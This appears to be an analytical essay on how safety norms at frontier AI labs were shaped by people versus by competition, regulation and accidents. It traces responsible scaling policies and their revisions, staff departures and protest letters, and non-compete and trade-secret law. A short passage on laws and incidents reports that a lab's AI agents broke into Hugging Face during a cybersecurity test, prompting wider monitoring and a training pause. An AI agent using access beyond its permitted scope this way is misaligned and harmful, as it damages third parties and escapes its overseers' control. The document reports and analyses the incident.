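In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American electricity companies had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff had also served in the nuclear navy. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

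The former officers were used to strict procedures, frequent inspections and managers who understood reactors in detail. Many electricity companies had been running their reactors much like coal plants, where a breakdown was expensive but rarely dangerous. INPO's inspectors graded each nuclear plant, and INPO shared the grades privately at a meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive with a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could ruin all their companies.

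That shared danger gave the companies a strong reason to cooperate. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issued no new operating licences for almost a year. The companies also shared liability under a 1975 law. If any American plant had a serious accident, the owners of every reactor could have to pay up to $5 million per reactor towards the damages. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988.

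The companies decided to create INPO before Wilkinson took charge, so naval officers can't be the main reason it exists. Naval experience also wasn't enough to prevent the accident. The four operators in the control room when it began had all served in the nuclear navy, but they were working with different equipment, training and management. People may lose much of a norm when they leave the organisation that supports it.

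INPO also needed the regulator, the NRC. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board condemning the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies worked much better once the regulator had shown it would close a plant.

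But liability and regulation did not determine what INPO would do. The companies could have spent their money on lobbying, or set up a body that only shared technical advice. The naval officers already knew how to run a demanding inspection system, and their reputation made it harder for executives to dismiss their criticism. Without them, the companies would probably still have created a safety body, but it might have been less strict or taken longer to become effective.

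It is harder to say how much safer INPO made the plants, because emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s while the NRC was also tightening its own rules. INPO continued its inspections after Wilkinson retired in 1984, as we would expect if its norms no longer depended on one person. But his successor, Zack Pate, was also a veteran of the nuclear navy, so the change did not test whether INPO could keep its standards without people from that background.

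## Who has shaped safety norms at frontier labs

Since 2023 frontier labs have published safety policies and dated each revision, so we can check whether the policies changed when particular people changed jobs, or when the labs faced new pressure from competition, law or accidents. Most of the people who wrote the first of these policies had met through OpenAI, and several had left it to found Anthropic.

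### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. They were worried about safety, but they had also fought with other leaders over power and credit, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Dario Amodei had kept Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, off the language-model project, and he felt that Sam Altman, the chief executive, underplayed his contributions. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. He later said there was no point in arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", Business Today (2026) reported.

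This resembles the spin-offs that Klepper and Thompson studied, in which disputes about strategy were hard to separate from disputes about control. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that serve the public good by studying AI's dangers and benefits. He thought the ideal mix was 25% market and 75% public good. OpenAI (2020) said the group's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

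Anthropic has since become a large business that competes with OpenAI for the same customers. It needs their money to pay for compute, as any frontier lab would, whoever founded it. So the two companies have become more alike in their products, as we would expect if competition determines what labs do.

### How the policies spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic loosely modeled these levels on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model's capabilities exceeded the company's safeguards. It also said it would not use rivals' dangerous models as an excuse to release one of its own.

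Similar policies followed over the next eight months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes a general guide to such policies |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
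| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks |

A small circle of people designed responsible scaling policies. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, and ARC Evals, which became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board, is married to Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic.

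But OpenAI wrote its own version without hiring anyone from Anthropic to do it. In October 2023 it put Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, in charge of a new team to test models for catastrophic risks and maintain a policy on those risks. Google DeepMind seems to have learned from documents. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists publications by the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI among its influences. The list doesn't show whether Google DeepMind would have written a framework without them.

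Governments gave the labs deadlines. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the technology secretary's request for companies' safety policies in September 2023, shortly before an international summit at Bletchley Park. In its update for that summit, OpenAI promised a Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where the signatories included Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver (UK Government). Samsung and Naver had few ties to the circle around Christiano, so personal contacts can't easily explain why they signed.

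However, the governments did not come up with the idea independently. When British officials recommended "responsible capability scaling" in a paper published alongside the companies' policies, they noted that several companies were already doing it.

Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. That timing is consistent with both companies copying Anthropic, but it fits the summit deadlines at least as well. Most likely, Christiano and a few others shaped the policies' content, while governments determined when most companies published them and how many did.

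The least demanding parts of frontier safety policies have spread furthest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and future updates, but only eight include conditions for halting development. Without Christiano and his colleagues, governments would probably still have persuaded labs to publish something about testing, but it is much less certain that those documents would have included a promise to stop. Christiano and his colleagues therefore probably affected the direction of safety policy more than its timing.

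### What the labs tightened and loosened

Each lab has revised its policy several times. The main changes were:

| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research | The longest gap allowed between full rounds of tests rose from three months to six |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | More on models inside the company that might act against its wishes | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk; safeguards may change if a rival's are weaker |
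| Anthropic, May 2025 | | The security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; safety reviews before large internal uses of some models | |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public reports on overall risk every three to six months | The promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Earlier tracking of less extreme risks | |
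| Anthropic, July 2026 | A duty to disclose when public reports leave something out | The company must show its full risk reports to at least 200 staff, rather than all with ordinary clearance |

Google DeepMind's changes to its safety framework mostly added procedures and more risks to cover (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions strengthened some parts of their frameworks and weakened others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, judged the 2025 version clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together, but too vague about safeguards to be "much of a commitment".

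Anthropic loosened some promises just as they were about to become hard to keep. In May 2025, the month it first had to apply its security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Its reason, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A company may understand a rule better once it has to apply it, but this timing is also what we would expect if labs keep their promises only while they are easy to keep.

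Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the promise to pause:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon.
- Governments had done less about safety than it had hoped.
- Some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. For example, RAND had concluded that it was not yet possible to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

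Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted.

All three labs now allow themselves to consider what rivals do. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind may consider whether an equally capable public model already has few safeguards, since releasing another would then add little risk.

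METR had suggested an exception of this kind in 2023. If a company used the exception, METR wanted it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's original policy allowed something similar only in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. One careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second promise. If every lab made that promise, they could all keep it whether they were all careful or all careless.

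Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause comes closest to testing whether people or pressures determine a lab's commitments. Dario Amodei ran the company both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it. Karnofsky, who had helped to frame such policies in 2023, helped to write the new one and defended it, arguing that he had always expected them to work mainly by leading to regulation. The promise became weaker under largely the same leaders, as competition grew stronger and federal regulation less likely.

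Anthropic's staff had changed more than its leaders, because the company had grown quickly. A source told Axios that Amodei worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. A company can break a promise more easily if fewer of its employees care about it. Some critics said people had joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause, but the company could still attract researchers like John Jumper four months after dropping that promise.

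### The staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and made Mira Murati his interim replacement (OpenAI, 2023). The directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

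The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so the cost of leaving, k in Klepper and Thompson's model, was close to zero. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but if the employees had left, the company would have had almost no researchers. The employees' power was collective, since hardly any of the 700 could have forced the board to back down alone.

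Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Many were loyal to him, and anyone who hesitated could see that nearly all their colleagues had signed.

The letter accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, which includes making AI safe. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it. But the directors had not told staff about any specific danger, so staff had little to weigh against pay and loyalty. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what staff would have done if Altman had wanted to release a model they thought dangerous.

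The letter did weaken one safeguard, the board's power to overrule the chief executive. Four weeks later OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it would release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions and the board could overrule them, but everyone at OpenAI had just seen the board lose when it overruled a chief executive.

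### When safety staff leave

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until May 2024, when Sutskever announced that he was leaving and Leike followed within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman's chiefs follows Ilya*). OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it.

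John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, took over research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In August he also left OpenAI to work on alignment at Anthropic. Altman called him "a brilliant researcher" in a farewell message quoted by Fortune (2024). In October Miles Brundage, who advised on whether OpenAI was ready for human-level AI, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well. Brundage said neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready.

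| | Before May 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | A separate team with two senior leaders | Members join other teams; Schulman leaves within three months |
| Published commitments | Preparedness Framework of December 2023 | The same framework until April 2025 |
| Practice | The team reportedly never gets the compute it was promised | Little public information |

OpenAI kept the same published safety policy for eleven months after Sutskever and Leike left, which is some evidence that its safety commitments did not depend on a few people. Their team had reportedly been short of compute while they were still there, even though Sutskever was a founder and the chief scientist. Their departures look more like a result of their lack of influence than the start of a decline in OpenAI's commitment to safety.

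Their research agenda survived the move better than their influence over OpenAI, because a researcher can take a question to a new lab much more easily than a company-wide rule. Leike joined Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of work. Anthropic later asked AI agents to study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem the Superalignment team had published on in 2023.

The Preparedness Framework also stayed in place as its leaders changed. Madry moved to other research in the summer of 2024, and others led the work until OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in early 2026. In January 2026, Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, left to join Anthropic's alignment team. These moves spread experience between the labs, but neither company announced a policy change because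 of them.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a small team that explained the company's mission to employees and the public, and called this a routine reorganisation. That month Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned, saying that people there found it hard to let their values govern their actions. Fifteen days after he resigned, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. His resignation can't have caused the change, because a complete rewrite of the policy must have taken longer than that. The same commercial pressures may have led to both.

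It is also hard to say who counts as safety staff. Lilian Weng led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, and she reportedly has a new job there working on AI that improves its successors. That work could make AI more dangerous or help people control it, depending on how she does it. Counting departures from teams with "safety" in their name is therefore a poor measure of how much a lab cares about safety.

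### Letters and protests since 2025

Staff protests have sometimes changed what a company promised, but not always for long. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025, the same day Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework (Google DeepMind). Some of DeepMind's London staff then tried to unionise, partly to resist military work, but Google did not restore the pledge.

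In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and other critics signed an open letter opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose legal authority over the nonprofit gave them the power to block the plan. In May, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

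The largest protest at frontier labs in 2026 was about the American military. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The government responded by barring Anthropic from Pentagon business, and Anthropic sued. Meanwhile, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon.

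Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI kept the agreement but soon added wording against domestic surveillance. Many customers were also angry, so we can't tell how much of this concession was due to staff.

These employees got much less than the signatories of the 2023 letter. They were a minority of the staff, most did not threaten to resign, and no one had offered to hire them all. This suggests that researchers' influence depends more on how many will leave and how easily they can find other jobs than on how strongly they object.

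Anthropic's refusal is better evidence that leaders matter. The company lost business by insisting on limits that OpenAI initially handled differently, though both faced the same government. But a reputation for caution can also attract customers and recruits. To Vima reports that people inside Anthropic describe its strategy as being the "healthy alternative" to other AI companies, so the refusal may have been partly commercial.

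### Laws and incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage severe risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit both the California and EU rules.

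These laws partly derive from the policies that Christiano and others designed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's rules. A few people may therefore have had a lasting effect by giving legislators something to copy, since a company can no longer drop its framework just because the people who wanted it have left.

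But legislators copied the duty to have a framework more than the promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law might discourage ambitious promises, since California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, and Anthropic now handles its legal duties in a separate document.

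Leading AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026, too late for it to explain any of the revisions above. In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Nobody can yet tell how independent those auditors will be, or whether their findings will delay a release.

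The clearest change in practice followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August the company said in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. That summer it also paused a major stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August.

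OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all such training, and all tests with tools, for models above a certain capability. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running those models. If that overhead applied to all of a lab's compute, and that compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the lab would fall about six weeks behind a rival that did no monitoring. That is a substantial delay in a market where leads often last only months, yet OpenAI accepted the added expense within weeks of the break-in.

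OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra's abilities as the reasons for its response, and the timing fits. Fear of regulators may also have contributed, since the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. OpenAI had also recently hired a head of preparedness from Anthropic. People still influenced the response, because the company used the "critical" risk category from a framework that Madry's team had written almost three years earlier.

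A few people determined much of what the early policies contained, and the policies remained after those people left their jobs. Judging by the timing, later changes in the published commitments are easier to explain by competition, governments and accidents than by who had recently joined or left.

This conclusion is better supported for what labs publish than for how they behave. OpenAI had a published framework throughout the period before the break-in, but its monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Anthropic found in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Outsiders know about these gaps only because the companies disclosed them. Published policies also would not show whether a respected researcher's resignation had made colleagues slower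 to report strange results or more willing to accept reassuring ones.

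## Non-competes and trade-secret suits

A lab that wants to keep its researchers can pay them more or make leaving harder. It can use a non-compete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. It can also sue the people who leave, or the companies that hire them, for taking trade secrets. Both methods affect how fast knowledge spreads between labs, and how easily a researcher who objects to a lab's conduct can resign and keep working in the field.

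### The trade-off

A company may not pay for research if its employees can take the results to a rival. An employee who knows the results can also demand more money to stay, which economists call a hold-up problem. But other companies learn from employees who leave, and some of those employees start new companies.

Some movement of employees to rivals can create more total value than none, but too much can stop a project from being funded. Suppose a project costs $10 million. It earns the company $14 million if the method stays secret, or $8 million if an employee takes it to a rival, in which case others gain $9 million. With a 50% chance of a leak, the company expects to earn $11 million and goes ahead. The expected total for the company and others is $15.5 million, compared with $14 million if nobody could leave. With an 80% chance of a leak, the company expects to earn only $9.2 million,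 so it cancels the project and nobody gains.

### Silicon Valley and Boston

In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson used this trade-off to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since the 1800s, while Massachusetts enforced them. Gilson argued that Californian engineers could therefore move between firms and start new ones, spreading know-how. California's rule predates the computer industry, so the industry's success can't be the reason for it.

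Defenders of non-competes dispute most of this story. They point out that Californian firms could retain people in other ways, such as deferred pay and lawsuits over trade secrets. Engineers around Boston also changed jobs and founded spin-offs often in the 1970s and 1980s. Boston's firms specialised in minicomputers, so the rise of the personal computer would have hurt them under any employment law. The region also recovered, especially in the life sciences. The defenders would keep the traditional test, under which judges enforce a non-compete only if its length, area and scope are reasonable.

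The critics are right that two regions can't settle the question, because they differed in too many ways.

### What happened when states changed their rules

A better test compares the same state before and after its rules change. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses an index that scores how easily employers in each American state could enforce non-competes from 1991 to 2014. The index changed 73 times, and about 90% of the changes came from court rulings, which are less likely than new laws to be a response to the state's economy. In 2002, for example, a Virginia judge held that letting someone keep their job was not enough compensation for signing a non-compete after they had started work.

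The team compared 15 states, from four years before their first change to ten years after it, with 11 states whose rules never changed. They converted their estimates into percentages like this:

change in patents = e^(β × change in index) − 1

They counted each patent according to how often later patents cited it. Within a given field of technology, β was −2.56. The average change was 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1, and e^(−2.56 × 0.080) is about 0.82, so an average-sized tightening cut patenting by about 18%. For states as a whole, the fall was about 16%. The other effects were smaller:

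| Outcome | Effect of an average-sized tightening |
|---|---|
| R&D spending by listed companies, relative to assets | +10.4% |
| Inventors changing employer | −3.5% |
| New businesses in innovative industries | −3.1% |
| Jobs created by those new businesses | −7.0% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | −16% to −18% |

Companies spent more on research when they could keep their staff, as the hold-up argument predicts. But listed companies produced about 27% fewer patents despite the extra spending.

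Companies don't seem to have simply kept more inventions secret instead of patenting them. Patenting also appeared to fall in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent almost everything, and companies became no more likely to report having valuable trade secrets. The inventions didn't just move to other states either. Johnson and colleagues estimated that if every state tightened its rules by the average amount, patenting in a typical field would fall by 23% nationwide.

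Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, studied similar changes in state rules and also found a fall in innovation. In a later summary, they put the fall in the number of corporate patents at about 14% within five years. An early draft of the other study, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, gave 16–19%. The two figures would be expected to differ because the 16–19% covers all patents, weights them by citations and averages over ten years, during which the effect kept growing.

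The teams disagree much more about how far job changes fell. Reinmuth and Rockall found that the share of inventors changing employer fell by 31%, about nine times the fall that Johnson and colleagues found. Patent records show a move only when an inventor files a patent with a new employer, so when inventors patent less, some moves go unrecorded. Johnson and colleagues corrected for this by simulating inventors who changed jobs at a constant rate. Without the correction, their coefficients imply a fall of about 11%. Differences in method may therefore explain part of the gap, but not obviously all of it.

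The evidence that stricter non-competes reduce patenting is stronger than the evidence about why they do. A 3.5% fall in movement seems too small to cut patenting by 16% on its own. Johnson and colleagues found that patenting fell most in the fields where movement fell most, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Reinmuth and Rockall found that patenting fell by 32% in young fields and 13% in older ones, so the harm could be unusually large in AI. But frontier labs keep many of their best methods secret, and neither study could count these methods. Johnson and colleagues also excluded California and Washington, where most of the largest American technology companies are based, from their main estimate because patenting there grew too fast in the 1990s for a fair comparison. Including the two states did not weaken the result.

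The hold-up problem is probably milder at a frontier lab than at most companies, because most of the money goes to chips. A researcher who resigns can take ideas but can't take those. Anthropic has made very large compute commitments even though it is based in California and can't stop its researchers from joining a rival.

### The rules for AI researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all headquartered in California. In 2023 the state extended its ban on non-competes to cover those signed elsewhere. Most researchers at American frontier labs can therefore start at a rival as soon as they resign.

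The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes across the United States in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The Workforce Mobility Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would limit non-competes. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, cites the bill among other measures in a policy brief.

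Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes six-month non-competes for some staff and a year of paid garden leave for some senior researchers. One former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said DeepMind staff wrote to him every week asking how to escape their contracts. Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively.

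A one-year restraint can remove most of what a rival gains from a recruit's secrets, but much less of what it gains from several years of the recruit's judgment. That judgment also gets somewhat worse during the year, because AI changes quickly and the researcher sees no new experimental results.

### Britain's plans for reform

In November 2025 the British government published four options for reform. Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026) sets them out. The table applies them to a DeepMind researcher with a twelve-month non-compete and a salary above any likely threshold, assuming that any limit on length is three months:

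| Option | What happens to the researcher's non-compete |
|---|---|
| Limit the length of all non-competes | Falls to three months |
| Ban all non-competes | Disappears |
| Ban them below a salary threshold | Stays at twelve months |
| Ban them below a threshold and limit them above it | Falls to three months |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority supported the last option. It thought a time limit alone would achieve too little, but a total ban was unnecessary because non-competes might encourage innovation among higher earners. About 26% of workers believe they have a non-compete, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). Some of them may be turning down jobs because of clauses that courts wouldn't enforce.

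TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, objected that non-competes give employers the confidence to invest. The government accepted in its paper that there was no consensus on whether a ban would increase or reduce innovation.

Pressure from AI companies grew in September 2026, when Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that non-competes would no longer be a "drag on innovation" (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Finance and consulting groups asked for reform instead of abolition (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget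 later that month gave employers little more detail (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). Nobody outside government can yet tell whether highly paid researchers could move at once or would still have to wait.

Even a complete ban might change less than the startups hope. In Britain, employees usually serve garden leave during their notice period, while they are still employed, so a ban on post-employment non-competes might not affect it. A lab could replace a twelve-month non-compete with a twelve-month notice period. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) predicts that firms will do this. The government has said it will also look at long notice periods.

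Garden leave at least requires the employer to keep paying the researcher. Six months of leave for a researcher earning $2 million a year costs $1 million, so an ordinary company would use it only for people whose knowledge is worth that much, but a frontier lab can afford it for hundreds of people.

### Suing over trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. California allows companies to sue over trade secrets even though it bans non-competes. A non-compete stops people from taking a job even if they have done nothing wrong, while a trade-secret suit in principle requires evidence that somebody took, disclosed or used a secret, or was about to.

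A trade-secret suit can work much like a non-compete. In 2017 Google accused Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving cars, of taking confidential files before leaving to found a company that Uber then bought. While the case was pending, the judge ordered Levandowski to stop working on the disputed technology. Uber settled for about $245 million soon after the trial began, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used Google's secrets.

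In some American states, a court can stop someone from taking a new job on the grounds that they could not do it without using their old employer's secrets. California's courts reject this doctrine, which is called inevitable disclosure. ScienceBlog describes research suggesting that the doctrine mainly benefits shareholders and most harms workers who have spent longest building their skills inside one company.

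Lawyers say AI companies are suing more often over trade secrets because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their methods (Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). Two disputes involve OpenAI.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A California judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order kept a researcher away from a rival, which a non-compete could not have done in California. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by xAI's former employees but not by OpenAI, and gave xAI a chance to amend it. The ruling did not decide whether any employee had taken secrets.

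In the second suit, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could also have learned secrets from candidates it never hired, which a non-compete would not have prevented. Apple had not proved its allegations when Axios reported the suit in July 2026.

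Trade-secret suits protect codified knowledge better than tacit knowledge. Copying a file usually leaves a record, but remembering which experiments failed does not. A researcher who takes no files and says nothing specific about the old lab's methods can still use years of experience to choose better experiments at the new one. However, the threat of a suit may discourage people from moving, especially to a startup that could not afford to defend them.

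### What restraints mean for safety

People who worry about dangerous AI might welcome anything that slows the spread of powerful methods. If fewer labs know how to build a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, there are fewer places where someone can misuse one or lose control of it. A longer lead could also give the leading lab time to be careful. In some circumstances, for example, Anthropic promises to delay a model only while it has a clear lead.

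But non-competes are a poor tool for this purpose. Labs use them to protect profits, so they have as much reason to stop a researcher from joining a careful rival as a careless one. They may also be unable to enforce the contract against someone who joins a company or government laboratory abroad. Rivals can also learn a lab's methods in other ways.

Restraints also slow the spread of safety knowledge. A twelve-month non-compete would have delayed Jan Leike's alignment research at Anthropic by a year. It would also have kept Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, from starting as OpenAI's head of preparedness until after the Hugging Face break-in. Labs publish much of their safety research, which reduces the loss, but Shlegeris pointed out that some of the most useful knowledge stays private.

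Non-competes also make leaving in protest more expensive. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of non-competes lowers workers' pay and mobility, partly because they have fewer other jobs to go to. Having fewer alternatives also weakens a threat to resign. If OpenAI's staff had faced a year without work in AI, far fewer might have signed the November 2023 letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

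In Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs, a non-compete raises k, the cost of leaving to start a rival. With k at 9, a lab whose other leaders want five weeks of testing before each release must test for slightly more than seven weeks to keep a leader who wants ten. If a non-compete raises k to 25, slightly more than five weeks is enough.

On the other hand, if the lab would have refused seven weeks of testing, a non-compete keeps the leader there to argue for caution, instead of leaving the lab to people who want less testing. Whether that is better depends on how much influence the leader has there and whether a new, more careful lab would have succeeded.

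Non-disclosure agreements also make protest harder, because someone who resigns may be unable to explain why. A researcher may be free to join a rival but still barred from telling anyone about a dangerous test result. In November 2026 DeepMind researchers were asking for freedom to discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Burnham's promise to limit such agreements covers victims of crime and workplace harassment. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, has called for AI insiders to be protected as well (Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026)).

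Whether restraints on moving are good for safety therefore depends mainly on what someone fears most:

| Main fear | Likely view of restraints |
|---|---|
| Many labs gain dangerous capabilities | Helpful, if other leaks don't undo the delay |
| The whole field moves too fast | Helpful if they reduce innovation, though they may also raise research spending |
| One lab gains too much power | Harmful, because rivals catch up more slowly |
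| Some labs lack good safety methods | Harmful, because experienced safety staff can't move quickly |

A government could try to separate these effects by exempting safety researchers from non-competes, but safety work often has commercial value too. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could plausibly say that almost any of its safety researchers knows something a competitor would pay for.

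## Immigration and where researchers work

Immigration law limits which country a researcher can work in, much as non-competes limit which employer they can join. Governments often want foreign researchers to come and contribute but don't want them to take what they learn to a rival country.

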